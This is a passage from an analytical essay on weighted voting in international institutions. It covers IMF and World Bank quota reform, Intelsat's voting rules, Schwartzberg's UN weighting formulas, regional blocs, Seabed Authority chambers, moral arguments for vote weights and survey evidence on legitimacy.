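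The sixteenth review of IMF quotas, which members approved in December 2023, avoided this problem. It would raise every quota by 50 per cent without redistributing voting power (*Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos*, 2026). The United States had not ratified the increase by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that the country remained committed to a "strong, quota-based" IMF. In October 2026 the committee of ministers that guides the IMF was still urging members to finish their domestic approvals.

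Members have left the redistribution of votes to a seventeenth review. They had promised to develop possible approaches by June 2025, but the Bretton Woods Project (2025) noted that they postponed the work to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. The ministers' committee, the IMFC, endorsed these Diriyah Guiding Principles in April 2026. At the committee's October meeting, China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for a new formula and a definite timetable, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*.

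A year earlier, the IMFC (2025) said that members' shares should better reflect their positions in the world economy, but that the poorest members should keep their current shares. Agreement is difficult because rich countries whose share of the world economy has shrunk would have to give up votes. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy together have 16.4 per cent of the votes, enough for them to block a realignment without American help.

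Developing countries have repeatedly objected to this, and have separately complained that powerful members influence IMF lending. TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms* reports that in July 2025 the group's finance ministers agreed on a joint reform proposal for the first time. They asked for new voting shares, a formula that would raise the quotas of developing countries, and an end to the custom of choosing a European to lead the IMF. The original five members (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have just over 14 per cent of the votes, slightly too few to block a decision that needs 85 per cent. The group's recent enlargement took it past 15 per cent, so its members could now block American and European proposals if they voted together, but this would not give them the new voting shares they want.

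The World Bank gives votes mainly according to members' shares of its capital and reviews those shares every five years. The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply* (October 2026) reports that China has about 6 per cent, less than half of what the Bank's own formula suggests, while the United States has about 16 per cent and a veto over major changes. A review of shareholdings that began in 2025 was still under way then, but American and other Western officials had slowed any change that would give China more votes, saying that members had not reached a consensus and that China lacked transparency. China had meanwhile become the fifth-largest donor to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries.

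Some rich members also worry about how the system looks. In a speech in October 2025, Britain's development minister pointed out that 24 low-income countries had 1.4 per cent of the Bank's shares while the six largest shareholders had 40 per cent (Chapman 2025, *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025, Development Committee plenary*). Chapman asked for more votes for the countries that rely on the Bank most. Weighting votes by reliance on the Bank differs from weighting them by population or contribution, since these countries pay in little and many are small.

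Large shareholders sometimes accept a smaller share, but they demand concessions in return. In 2017 the United States rejected a request to increase the World Bank's capital. In 2018 it agreed to a $13 billion increase that also gave China more votes, after the Bank promised to lend less to better-off countries and charge them more. TRT World's *World Bank shareholders approve $13 billion capital increase* reports that China supported the extra money but had reservations about the new lending policies.

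### Intelsat and votes by use

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a clearer example of what weighted votes can offer a leading state. In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a network alone. It preferred an international network, mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and reach developing countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which argues for a similar AI project. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory. But it kept the first negotiations outside the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to insist on one state, one vote.

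The founders signed a temporary treaty in 1964, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's votes equalled its percentage contribution to the costs. The founders set contributions by expected use, which they estimated from telephone traffic. They counted international calls and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. Members that joined later could have no more than 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent.

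The United States started with 61 per cent of the votes, so a simple majority would have let it decide everything. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, contracts and the type of satellite, the treaty therefore required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. At the start this meant 73.5 per cent of the total, so the United States needed 12.5 per cent from other members, who could not pass these decisions without it.

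If 60 days passed without a decision, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some of these matters. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 per cent between them. The European members could therefore delay a proposal by voting against it together, but the United States could eventually pass it with the support of those three countries. If new members had taken their full 17 per cent, the three countries' combined share would have fallen to about 7 per cent, and the United States would have needed at least one more partner.

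The rule did not name the United States, which had a veto only while its share of the votes stayed above 43.75 per cent. At or below that share, the other members could have reached the required total without the largest member. The limit on newcomers' votes kept the United States' share from falling that far.

The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system and the treaty promised a permanent agreement later, when they expected to be in a stronger position. Talks on that agreement began in 1969. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973 and gave the United States much less control. No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much of the system their country used. The board divided any excess equally among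 the other governors.

This rule combined a ceiling with a small fixed base. Suppose a board had 20 governors and one represented 52 per cent of all use. The other 19 would split the 12 percentage points above the ceiling equally, gaining 0.63 points each. A governor with 2 per cent would then have almost a third more votes, while one with 10 per cent would have only about 6 per cent more.

The permanent treaty also removed the American veto. If the board could not agree unanimously, it could pass a substantive decision in either of two ways:

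- at least four governors voted in favour and had two-thirds of the votes between them;
- all the governors except three voted in favour, whatever their votes.

A governor with 40 per cent of the votes could prevent a two-thirds majority, but on a board of 20, any 17 governors could still pass the proposal. To block a proposal, the largest member therefore needed three other governors to vote against it or abstain. Five or more small members from the same region could share a governor even if they hardly used the system, though the number of such seats was limited. A separate assembly gave every state one vote.

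Intelsat's weights also adjusted more easily than the IMF's. Under the permanent treaty, a member's investment share followed its use of the satellites, and its votes on the board changed with that share. A member did not have to consent each time it lost votes. The IMF's reform has therefore been slow because of its rules for changing weights. A body that weights votes by contribution can avoid this problem by writing regular updates into its treaty.

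Getting a leading state to accept such updates is harder. The United States agreed to give up its dominant position in Intelsat when it wanted a quick agreement and cared most about the early choice of satellites. Forethought notes that the United States tried to make the temporary arrangements last as long as possible. Weighted votes let it share the project while keeping control of the decisions it cared about most, but they were not the only reason it took part. It had committed itself to an international system before the negotiations began.

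ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, also ties votes to contributions, but relies less on weighted voting. The European Union pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9 per cent each. The ITER Council must be unanimous on some matters, such as appointing the director-general and admitting new members. On most others, it holds a weighted vote only if it cannot reach consensus. India and South Korea contribute equally, so they have the same claim to votes, although India has about 28 times as many people.

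## Regional blocs with weighted votes

The IMF weights votes by economic size and the European Union weights them by population. The formula that Schwartzberg, an American geographer, proposed for the UN General Assembly counts both, and statehood as well:

W = (P + C + M) / 3.

Here P, C and M are a state's percentage shares of world population, the regular UN budget and UN membership. Schwartzberg later adapted the formula to a Security Council in which regional blocs would cast weighted votes.

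### The formula with current data

The table compares three sets of published weights with a new calculation based on UN population estimates for 2025 and the UN's scale of budget contributions for 2025 to 2027. China has 17.2 per cent of the world's people and owes 20.0 per cent of the UN budget. India has 17.8 per cent of the people and owes 1.1 per cent of the budget, while the United States has 4.2 per cent and owes 22.0 per cent.

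| State | Published, 2003 data | Published, 2013 | Published, with GDP in place of contributions | Recalculated, 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| China | 7.7% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| India | 6.0% | 7.1% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| A microstate | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

The 2013 weights come from Schwartzberg's book *Transforming the United Nations System*, which Oughton summarises in *Main Points of Professor Joseph Schwartzberg's Transforming the United Nations System*. China's weight is based on a budget share of 12.4 per cent, more than twice what the UN charged it at the time, so the weights probably reflect national income rather than actual UN charges.

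China's weight has risen by nearly two-thirds since 2003 because its share of the budget has grown from 1.5 to 20 per cent, even though its share of the world's people has fallen. India now has more people than China but only about half its weight. The formula is therefore not strictly a population discount, although it does narrow the differences between states. Most of the narrowing comes from the membership term, which divides a third of all votes equally among states.

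Schwartzberg expected this help for small states to shrink. After about fifteen years the Assembly might adopt (2P + 2C + M)/5, and later (3P + 2C + M)/6. With 2025 data, the second formula would raise India's weight to 9.3 per cent and halve a microstate's to 0.09 per cent.

Schwartzberg would count only the contributions a state has paid over about three years. If the United States paid nothing for that long, its weight would fall to 1.6 per cent and China's would rise above 14 per cent. The rule gives states a reason to pay, but it also means that if a large state withheld money in a dispute, its rivals would gain voting weight.

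In *The General Assembly*, Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff replace contributions with a state's share of world GDP. They average GDP at market exchange rates with GDP adjusted for price differences, partly to reassure developing countries that the measure is not biased against them. Using GDP instead of the budget shares for 2019 to 2021 raises India's share of the votes from 6.4 to 7.9 per cent and lowers Japan's from 3.6 to 2.5 per cent.

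They acknowledge that their formula rewards governments for growing their populations and economies faster than the world average, and they regard it as transitional. They also propose that each state send representatives in proportion to its weight, and that citizens eventually elect all of these representatives. Members of one country's delegation could then vote against each other instead of casting the state's votes as a block.

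### From states to twelve regions

Schwartzberg's 2004 plan for the Security Council had 18 seats with one vote each. Any state with more than 4 per cent of the Assembly weights would get a seat, as would any group of like-minded states that together passed 4 per cent and had more than 1 per cent of the world's people. The 2013 plan instead divides the world into twelve regions with weighted votes. A state forms a region alone if its shares of population and contributions add up to more than 12 per cent, which only the United States, China and India achieve. The membership term becomes one-twelfth for every region:

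W = (P + C + 8.333) / 3.

The table sets the published regional weights beside the total that each region's members would have in the General Assembly under the original formula.

| Region | States | Council weight | Members' total in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, with Cyprus and Israel | 41 | 13.7% | 18.0% |
| China | 1 | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| United States | 1 | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| India | 1 | 9.7% | 7.1% |
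| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Africa south of the Sahara | 44 | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| East Asia without China | 6 | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Southeast Asia | 12 | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| West Asia, non-Arab | 12 | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Arab League | 21 | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| Russia and five neighbours | 6 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Pacific islands | 15 | 4.7% | 4.5% |

Grouping states into regions shifts votes towards regions with few members. The three single-state regions each gain 2.6 percentage points, while sub-Saharan Africa loses nearly five. Every region with more than the average of 16 members loses vote share. With 2025 data, the Council weights would be 15.2 per cent for China, 11.5 for the United States and 9.1 for India.

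A substantive decision would need two-thirds of the weighted votes, from regions that together contain more than half of the world's people. Two-thirds suits these weights because it is close to the quota at which voting power matches voting weight, which is about 65 per cent by the formula. But the United States, China and India together have 34.7 per cent of the weighted votes, so they could jointly block any substantive decision even if the other 190 states supported it.

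### Discounting before or after adding

A plan that groups states and also discounts population must specify whether to add the states' populations before or after discounting them. Africa has about 1,500 million people in 54 states. Adding their populations and then taking the square root gives Africa a weight of √1,500, or about 39. Taking each state's square root first and then adding would give about 285 if all 54 states were the same size, but gives roughly 240 because their populations are very unequal. China, a single state of about 1,400 million people, gets 37 either way.

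Both methods follow the square root rule, but in a body consisting only of Africa and China, Africa would have 51 per cent of the votes under the first method and, if its states had equal populations, 88 per cent under the second.

The difference arises because votes per person fall as population grows, so a merged state has fewer votes than its parts had separately. For any two populations A and B,

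v(A + B) < v(A) + v(B).

Every strict population discount therefore gives states more votes in total if they split and fewer if they merge. Only votes proportional to population avoid this. Under a power rule with exponent a, a state that divides into n equal parts multiplies its total votes by n^(1−a). For 54 parts, the multiple is 7.3 under the square root (a = 0.5), 1.5 at a = 0.9 and 1.2 at a = 0.95.

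The membership term also penalises merging, so Schwartzberg would let states that unite keep their separate weights for up to fifteen years. The Soviet Union's three General Assembly seats, counting those of Ukraine and Belarus, are a loose precedent. A treaty could discourage splitting by making successor states share their predecessor's votes, but each would then have fewer votes than other states of its size.

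By Penrose's argument, if African states vote separately, each should have power proportional to the square root of its own population. If they first agree on a common position and one delegate casts the whole vote, the bloc's power should be proportional to the square root of its total population. A bloc that voted as one but kept the sum of its members' separate weights would give each African citizen several times the influence of a Chinese citizen.

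The calculation changes slightly if the bloc's governments, rather than its citizens, vote to decide its position. Suppose that each state's power inside the bloc is proportional to the square root of its population and that no state dominates. The bloc's weight should still be proportional to the square root of its total population, but the extra stage of voting leaves each citizen with about 20 per cent less influence than a citizen of a single state with the same population as the bloc. Raising the bloc's weight by about a quarter would make their influence equal.

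### How a bloc settles its vote

A region's weight does not show which of its members will control it. Science for Peace's *Rational Scheme for a Reformed UN Security Council* (2004) lists the blocs that Schwartzberg imagined under the earlier plan. One was Western Europe, with a total weight of 4.89: France 2.62, the Netherlands 0.84, Switzerland 0.63, Belgium 0.60 and a fifth state 0.20. The table shows how different internal rules would affect France and the smallest member. Its power figures are Penrose–Banzhaf indices for votes inside the bloc.

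| Internal rule | France | Smallest member | Who loses influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of weights | Power of 1 | Power of 0 | All of France's partners |
| Majority of states | Power of 0.375 | Power of 0.375 | France |
| Unanimity | Power of 0.0625 | Power of 0.0625 | Members that want the bloc to act |
| Rotation | Decides one term in five | Decides one term in five | France, and whoever is waiting for a turn |
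| Split vote | Casts 2.62 | Casts 0.20 | Small members that could have swung the whole bloc |

If members weight their internal votes, a member with more than half of the bloc's weight can control the bloc's whole vote. France has a weight of 2.62 in Western Europe and its partners have 2.27 combined, so France would decide every question and cast their votes as well as its own. The United Kingdom would control a Northern European bloc in the same way, with 2.33 of 4.60, and Germany would control a bloc with Austria, with 3.84 of 4.37. The 2013 regions mostly avoid this by putting the large European states together. But if members voted by their Assembly weights, Japan would have about 63 per cent of the weight in the East Asian region, which includes both Koreas, and Russia would have about 57 per cent in its own region.

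Giving each member one vote protects small states but can leave most of a region's people on the losing side. In Western Europe, any three of France's partners could commit the whole bloc against France. An outside power could also concentrate its pressure on the few governments needed for an internal majority.

Any internal majority rule has another drawback, which is that the bloc adds the outvoted states' weight to the side they opposed. Suppose a Council decision needs two-thirds of the weight, and regions with exactly that share support it, each by a bare internal majority. States with little more than a third of the total weight could then pass it. Schwartzberg's additional population requirement would not prevent this, because it counts everyone in a supporting region, including the people of states that voted no.

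Splitting the vote solves that problem, though the IMF's constituencies cannot do it. The delegate casts each member's share as that member wishes, so no member's weight counts towards a side it opposes. But members that split their votes are no longer a bloc in any important sense, and the arrangement mainly reduces the number of seats needed. Small members also lose influence, because a state with 0.20 of the weight can no longer swing the bloc's full 4.89.

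Under rotation, each state has full control during its term and none between terms. Schwartzberg's imagined West African bloc had 21 members and three-year terms, so with equal turns Nigeria would represent it once every 63 years. Schwartzberg expected delegates to consult their partners constantly and suggested that a bloc could recall one who did not. Instead of rotating, a bloc could nominate two to five candidates and let the whole General Assembly elect one. Schwartzberg thought this would favour able people and give them more authority. It would also let states outside the bloc reject the candidate whom most of its members preferred.

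A member's ability to leave can matter as much as its vote. In the 2004 plan, Austria could never outvote Germany, but Germany's weight of 3.84 per cent was below the 4 per cent threshold, so Germany would have lost its guaranteed seat if Austria had left. A bloc of non-Arab Islamic states had only 4.21 per cent and would have fallen below the threshold without Turkey's 0.70 per cent. Such members could demand concessions out of proportion to their size. States that no bloc needed had no such leverage. About thirty of them, including Russia, Canada, Australia and Bangladesh, remained outside the imagined blocs and would have competed for two seats.

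Fixed regions remove most of this bargaining, although the 2013 plan would let a country divide its weight between two regions. ORF's *The last reform regionalist logic for a new UN Security Council* instead proposes nine collective seats for self-formed groups, each free to set its own rules on member discipline. The Institute for Security Studies' *UN Security Council* would let regions such as Europe and the African Union each act as one, alongside global powers with extra votes but no veto. Either approach still requires a choice among internal rules.

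### Fair to regions or fair to countries

The present Security Council already mixes the two ideas, because states win elected seats through regional groups but vote as individual countries. Gould and Rablen (2016), in *Equitable representation in councils*, extended Penrose's reasoning to bodies like this, where most states have a seat only some of the time. In their model a country holds a national vote, may or may not be on the Council that year, and follows its national result if it is. A citizen's expected influence is the product of three quantities:

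- the chance of deciding the national vote;
- the chance that the country has a seat;
- the country's voting power when it has one.

Equity between countries requires this product to be the same for every citizen in the world. A country could therefore have a veto without violating equity if it sat on the Council rarely enough. To measure equity between regions, Gould and Rablen assume instead that each region holds one ballot and that all its Council members vote according to the result.

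They estimated each country's chance of election from its population, income and time since its last term, then simulated 100,000 years of Council elections. Their model allows both citizens and states to abstain, which matters because an abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto.

The United Kingdom had about 22 times its fair level of expected voting power and China nearly 5 times, while Dominica had less than 1 per cent of its fair level. The veto explains only part of the permanent members' excess power. In the model, a permanent member has 3.3 times the voting power of an elected one while both are on the Council, and it also sits every year. With a veto, China would have its fair level if it sat for about 24 years in every hundred, the United States for 12, and the United Kingdom and France for 6 each. India, with an ordinary vote, would need to sit for about 76.

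Imbalances between regions were smaller than those between countries. Eastern Europe had just over twice its fair share of power, and Western Europe and its associated states had about 1.6 times theirs. Asia had 63 per cent of its fair share, Latin America and the Caribbean 36 per cent, and Africa a little over a quarter. On a scale where 1 is perfect equity, the Council scored 0.65 for regions and 0.51 for countries over time.

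In practice, no design can satisfy both standards, again because of the order of operations. Fairness between regions voting as blocs depends on the square root of each region's total population, while fairness between countries depends on the sum of the square roots of their separate populations. In *Reform of the United Nations Security Council* (2014), Gould and Rablen set each region's fair share by the sum of the square roots, because they assumed that its members voted separately. In 2016 they modelled regions as blocs and used the square root of the total population.

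All these figures assume that citizens vote independently, but real election results contradict this. Gould and Rablen also consider the case where everyone in a country agrees. The Council then scores worse on equity between countries (0.31) but better on equity between regions (0.71). If everyone in a region agreed, every region should have equal power regardless of its population, as under the equal-welfare standard.

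States in the same region do not seem to agree much. Gould and Rablen cite research which found that, in the General Assembly, Council members voted no more like the rest of their region than like the UN as a whole. States also spend heavily on campaigns for Council seats, which would make little sense if a neighbour represented them just as well. Schwartzberg argued that elected members do not even try to represent their regions. A bloc with a binding internal vote would force them to represent their regions, but it would also override real disagreements.

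In the 2014 simulations, replacing the ten elected seats with seats that rotated within each region made the Council less fair, since states with few people got as many turns as populous ones. Having the European Union act as a single permanent member made the Council fairer on the overall measure and raised the share of voting combinations that could pass a resolution from 1.0 to 1.7 per cent. It did so by replacing the British and French vetoes with one, so the result no longer applies directly now that the United Kingdom has left the Union.

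### Chambers that must not object

Regions can also act as separate chambers, each with the power to block a decision. This protects a region of any size from being outvoted, as a bloc with 12 per cent of the votes can be when weighted votes are added together. It also makes decisions much harder to reach. If twelve equal blocs voted yes or no at random, a proposal would reach two-thirds about 19 per cent of the time, but all twelve would agree to it only once in 4,096 votes.

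The International Seabed Authority uses chambers defined by economic interest instead of region. Its Council has 36 members. Four are major consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, four are among the largest investors in seabed mining, and four are major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. Another six represent developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked or island states, and the remaining 18 are chosen for geographical balance. Each of the first three groups is a chamber, and the developing countries in the last two groups together form a fourth.

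The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a substantive decision generally needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. An evenly divided chamber therefore cannot block a decision, but three of the four consumer states can defeat one that all 33 other members support. If members' weights were instead added together and a decision needed two-thirds of the total, a group would need more than a third of the total weight to block it.

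The rule is reversed for mining applications. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends one, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investor states can block a rejection. Whether chambers favour inaction therefore depends on what happens when the Council fails to agree.

Governments adopted these rules in 1994, largely to bring in the United States and other industrial countries. Ronald Reagan had refused to sign the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, partly because the United States would not have had enough say over seabed mining. The 1994 agreement reserved a place in the consumers' chamber for the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States. Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom joined within three years.

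The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention, which would take two-thirds of the senators voting. In 2012, 34 senators declared that they opposed it, enough to defeat it. They objected to giving an international body authority over American companies and a share of mining revenue, and no voting rule could have met these objections. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, outside the Authority's system. The United States' reserved place on the Council is still empty, although the chambers gave the country most of the protection its negotiators had asked for.

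## What would make a discounted vote legitimate

Calling a voting rule legitimate can mean either that good moral reasons support it or that the people and governments living under it accept it. States can reject a fair rule or accept an unfair one. The United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority even though its chambers satisfied American negotiators. Moral argument can settle only whether good reasons support a rule, so acceptance has to be studied through surveys and experiments.

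### Four grounds for a vote

Disputes over voting weights draw on four moral arguments. The table lists the premises of each argument and the number of votes they imply for a state with N people.

| Argument | Premises | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| States are equals | Each state is a people governing itself. Binding decisions limit self-government. Large peoples have no greater right to it than small ones. | One per state |
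| Persons are equals | Decisions affect people, whose interests matter equally. States only pass on their citizens' views. | N, or √N if citizens form opinions independently |
| Influence should follow stakes | Decisions affect some people more than others. Those with little to lose should not overrule those with much to lose. | N × average stake per person |
| Influence should follow contribution or capacity | A body depends on the members that pay for it or carry out its decisions. Those members should direct it. | Set by money or capability, regardless of N |

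Article 2 of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, but the Charter also gives five of them a veto. Sovereign equality protects a state from rules it has not agreed to, but it does not determine how many votes the state should have in a body it chooses to join. A small state that ratifies a treaty with weighted votes is exercising its sovereignty. The argument for equal votes is stronger when a state cannot realistically stay out, because its consent then means little.

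The argument from persons starts from the fact that states with few people can decide the outcome when every state has one vote. The 65 least populous UN members have about 1 per cent of the world's people, as Schwartzberg pointed out in a 2017 article for WFM Canada, a world federalist group, but they can block any General Assembly decision that needs a two-thirds majority. The argument leads to votes proportional to the square root of population only if citizens form their opinions independently, a result that *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* calls "knife-edged".

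In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend the argument from stakes, which holds that people with more at stake in a decision should have more say in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it. Equal votes show equal respect when everyone has about the same at stake, as in a national election. When stakes are unequal, equal votes let people whom a decision barely affects overrule people whose lives it changes. Giving more say to those most affected also gives everyone more control over their own life.

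Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that if each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose, and people vote according to their interests, the option with the greater total welfare always wins. The total can give extra weight to the worst-off. If 60 people would each gain one unit from a proposal and 40 would each lose three, it would pass by simple majority, although the losses are twice the gains. With proportional votes, the opponents have 120 votes against 60 and the proposal fails. Officials need to know only how much each person has at stake, since the votes show who gains and who loses.

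The weights in the theorem change with every pair of options, so no fixed table of votes can satisfy it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the theorem as a guideline. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, criticise their weights and propose a different criterion based on personal autonomy. An international body could approximate stakes by using different weights for different subjects. The Seabed Authority does something similar when it puts investors and mineral exporters in separate chambers. However, every government would have a reason to exaggerate what it stood to lose.

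The argument from contribution is the weakest of the four as a claim about fairness. Democracies do not give taxpayers votes in proportion to their taxes. Contributions also measure a country's wealth better than its sacrifice. According to the World Inequality Database (2026), poorer countries pay 26 times as much for each IMF vote, relative to GDP, as rich countries do.

Weighting votes by expertise faces a different objection. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because knowing more does not entitle anyone to represent other people's interests. They think experts should instead influence decisions by persuading the voters. They allow an exception where everyone wants the same outcome and people differ only in what they know, but this is seldom true of states. A body may still have to offer a rich or technically advanced state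 extra votes to get it to join, which is a practical reason to grant them but does not make them fair.

### Is discounting more than a compromise?

Schwartzberg defended the three-part formula for the General Assembly as a trade-off. The population term would appeal to poor, populous states, the contributions term to rich ones, and the membership term to small ones, but each group would have to give something up.

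Some discounts have a better basis than that. If another win is worth less to people who already win often, a discount maximises total welfare, though usually a mild one. And if self-governing peoples and individual persons both have genuine claims, a fair rule has to count both. The most natural way is to give each state an equal vote plus votes in proportion to its population, or to require majorities of both states and population, as the EU Council does. Neither argument supports setting votes by the logarithm of population, and either would lead to the square root only by coincidence.

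The proportions do not follow from principle either. Two people can agree on what matters even if one would divide half of all votes equally among states and the other would divide only a tenth that way. The choice between these shares is a compromise. It can still have moral force if all sides had a fair chance to shape it, but it has much less if small states got their votes by threatening to block the treaty, or large states by threatening to walk away.

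A body's powers also affect how far it may depart from equal votes per person, as Germany's constitutional court recognised in its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty. A body that could imprison people or tax them directly would need a stronger justification for giving some of them less voting weight than others.

### India, Malta and Tuvalu

India has about 2,650 times as many people as Malta. The table shows how much influence an Indian citizen would have relative to a Maltese citizen under four rules, assuming a state's power is proportional to its votes. The last column uses the pattern that Gelman and colleagues found in real elections, where margins narrow only slightly as electorates grow.

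| Rule | India's votes for each Maltese vote | Votes per Indian | Influence per Indian, independent opinions | Influence per Indian, real margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Square root | 52 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Power 0.9 | 1,200 | 0.45 | 23 | 1 |
| Proportional | 2,650 | 1 | 52 | 2.2 |

Under the square root rule, India has a fiftieth as many votes per citizen as Malta. This could be defended if citizens' opinions were independent, because an Indian and a Maltese citizen would then have the same chance of changing a decision. But with margins like those in real elections, the Indian has about 4 per cent of the Maltese citizen's influence and a good reason to object. If votes were instead proportional to population to the power of 0.9, India would still have less than half as many votes per citizen, but with those margins the two citizens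 would have equal influence, so the objection would be much weaker.

Which communities count as states is largely an accident of history, and a steep discount increases the effect of that accident on voting power. The defender could also say that Malta deserves to be heard as a people with its own government, but the same reasoning would support a vote for Uttar Pradesh, an Indian state of more than 200 million people with its own elected government, which would have none.

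Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, faces submersion by rising seas, so its people have much more at stake in a decision on emissions than most others. If the decision mattered a thousand times as much to each Tuvaluan as to the average person elsewhere, Tuvaluans would together have as much at stake as 10 million other people, or about 0.12 per cent of the world's population. Schwartzberg's formula would give Tuvalu 0.17 per cent of the votes, and one state, one vote would give it 0.52 per cent. Both shares are larger than even this generous estimate of its stakes would justify, but Tuvalu could still be outvoted, by as much as 192 to 1 under one state, one vote.

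Discounted votes also match stakes poorly. Many more people could lose their homes to the sea in low-lying Bangladesh than in Tuvalu. By the argument from stakes, each of them has the same claim as a Tuvaluan, but a discount gives them far fewer votes per head. It also gives Tuvaluans extra votes on subjects that affect them no more than anyone else. If officials count residents, Tuvalu would lose votes as its people fled. Under a square-root rule, it would lose half its votes once three-quarters of its population had left. Counting citizens wherever they live would prevent this.

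Tuvaluans would also lose a self-governing country, and adding up individual losses does not fully capture that. The argument from state equality is strongest here, but it supports compensation, or a veto over decisions aimed at Tuvalu in particular, better than it supports extra voting weight on every subject.

### Governments that do not represent their people

The most serious objection to counting people is that governments cast the votes. If citizens cannot choose or remove their government, weighting votes by population gives their rulers more power for ruling more people. Proportional weights would give China's government about 17 per cent of the votes, and its citizens would have no free election in which to object to how it used those votes. Where this is so, the argument from persons fails, because it depends on states passing on their citizens' views.

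The rule of one state, one vote has a version of the same problem, since it gives a dictatorship the same vote as a democracy. Discounting does not solve the problem, because it reduces the votes of large democracies such as India as well as those of large autocracies.

Taking votes away from such governments could leave their people's interests without any representation. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider a related problem for children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. They argue that everyone's interests deserve representation in proportion to their stakes, and that the trustee for a person who cannot take part should be whoever is most likely to serve that person's interests. Citizens of a dictatorship are competent adults whose rulers prevent them from choosing, so a trustee is a poor substitute for a vote. But it is still useful to ask how well a government serves its people's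 interests on each issue, because an unelected government might represent them fairly well on controlling an epidemic and very badly on surveillance.

One reform would replace government delegates with elected ones. Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, quoted in *World Parliamentary Assembly*, expect them to form coalitions around outlook and interests instead of nationality. Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* gives the example of Brazil with a dozen votes, which could let communities in the Amazon vote differently from residents of the capital.

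But free elections would divide the delegations of democracies, while autocracies could keep theirs united. Suppose two countries have 100 delegates each. If the democracy's delegates split 55 to 45, they add a net 10 votes to one side, while the autocracy's delegates, voting together, add 100. Electing delegates could therefore increase the relative power of the governments the reform was meant to restrain.

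A second chamber would seat representatives of the people alongside the existing house of governments. If decisions needed both houses, an autocracy's votes in the house of governments would not be enough to pass anything. But its rulers could still control who represented their country in the second house, either by managing the election or by having a parliament they controlled choose the representatives. A second house with a veto would also make decisions harder to reach, while one that only advised would leave the governments' voting power unchanged.

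Founders could instead make weights conditional on democratic standards. A state that held free elections might get its full population weight, while others kept only a basic vote. This addresses the objection directly, but whoever judged the elections could shift the balance of votes. After a coup, citizens would also lose their population weight in the organisation just after losing their vote at home. Above all, large autocracies would probably refuse to join, so conditional weights suit only a body that can do its work without those states.

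Citizens of democracies may worry about sharing power with other states. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* reports that support for a world government averages 75 per cent in countries that are partly free or not free and is lower in free ones. It suggests that people in free countries may fear losing democratic privileges.

### What people accept

Experiments on the IMF offer the most direct evidence that voting power affects public acceptance. *Descriptive Representation in International Organizations* (McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of 1,693 people in Argentina, 1,840 in Turkey and 2,191 in China. Respondents were randomly divided into three groups. One group read only a short description of the IMF. The second also read that reforms had shifted decision-making power from rich countries to developing ones, and the third also read that rich countries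 held much more of that power. Respondents then said how far they supported their country's involvement with the IMF.

The group that read about the reform was more supportive than the group that read about inequality, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale in Turkey and nearly 0.4 on an eleven-point scale in China. In Argentina the difference was 0.16 points on a five-point scale after adjusting for respondents' characteristics, but it was not statistically significant without that adjustment. These effects are small, about 4 or 5 per cent of the scale. The reform group was more likely to think that the IMF treated borrowers fairly, which seems to explain its greater support. There was little sign that it expected better loan terms.

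The published version is *Developing-Country Representation and Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* (McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues, 2024). *Good Governance and the Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Custer, Heinzel and colleagues) reports that this version also covers South Africa and again finds that more equal representation makes the IMF's procedures seem more legitimate.

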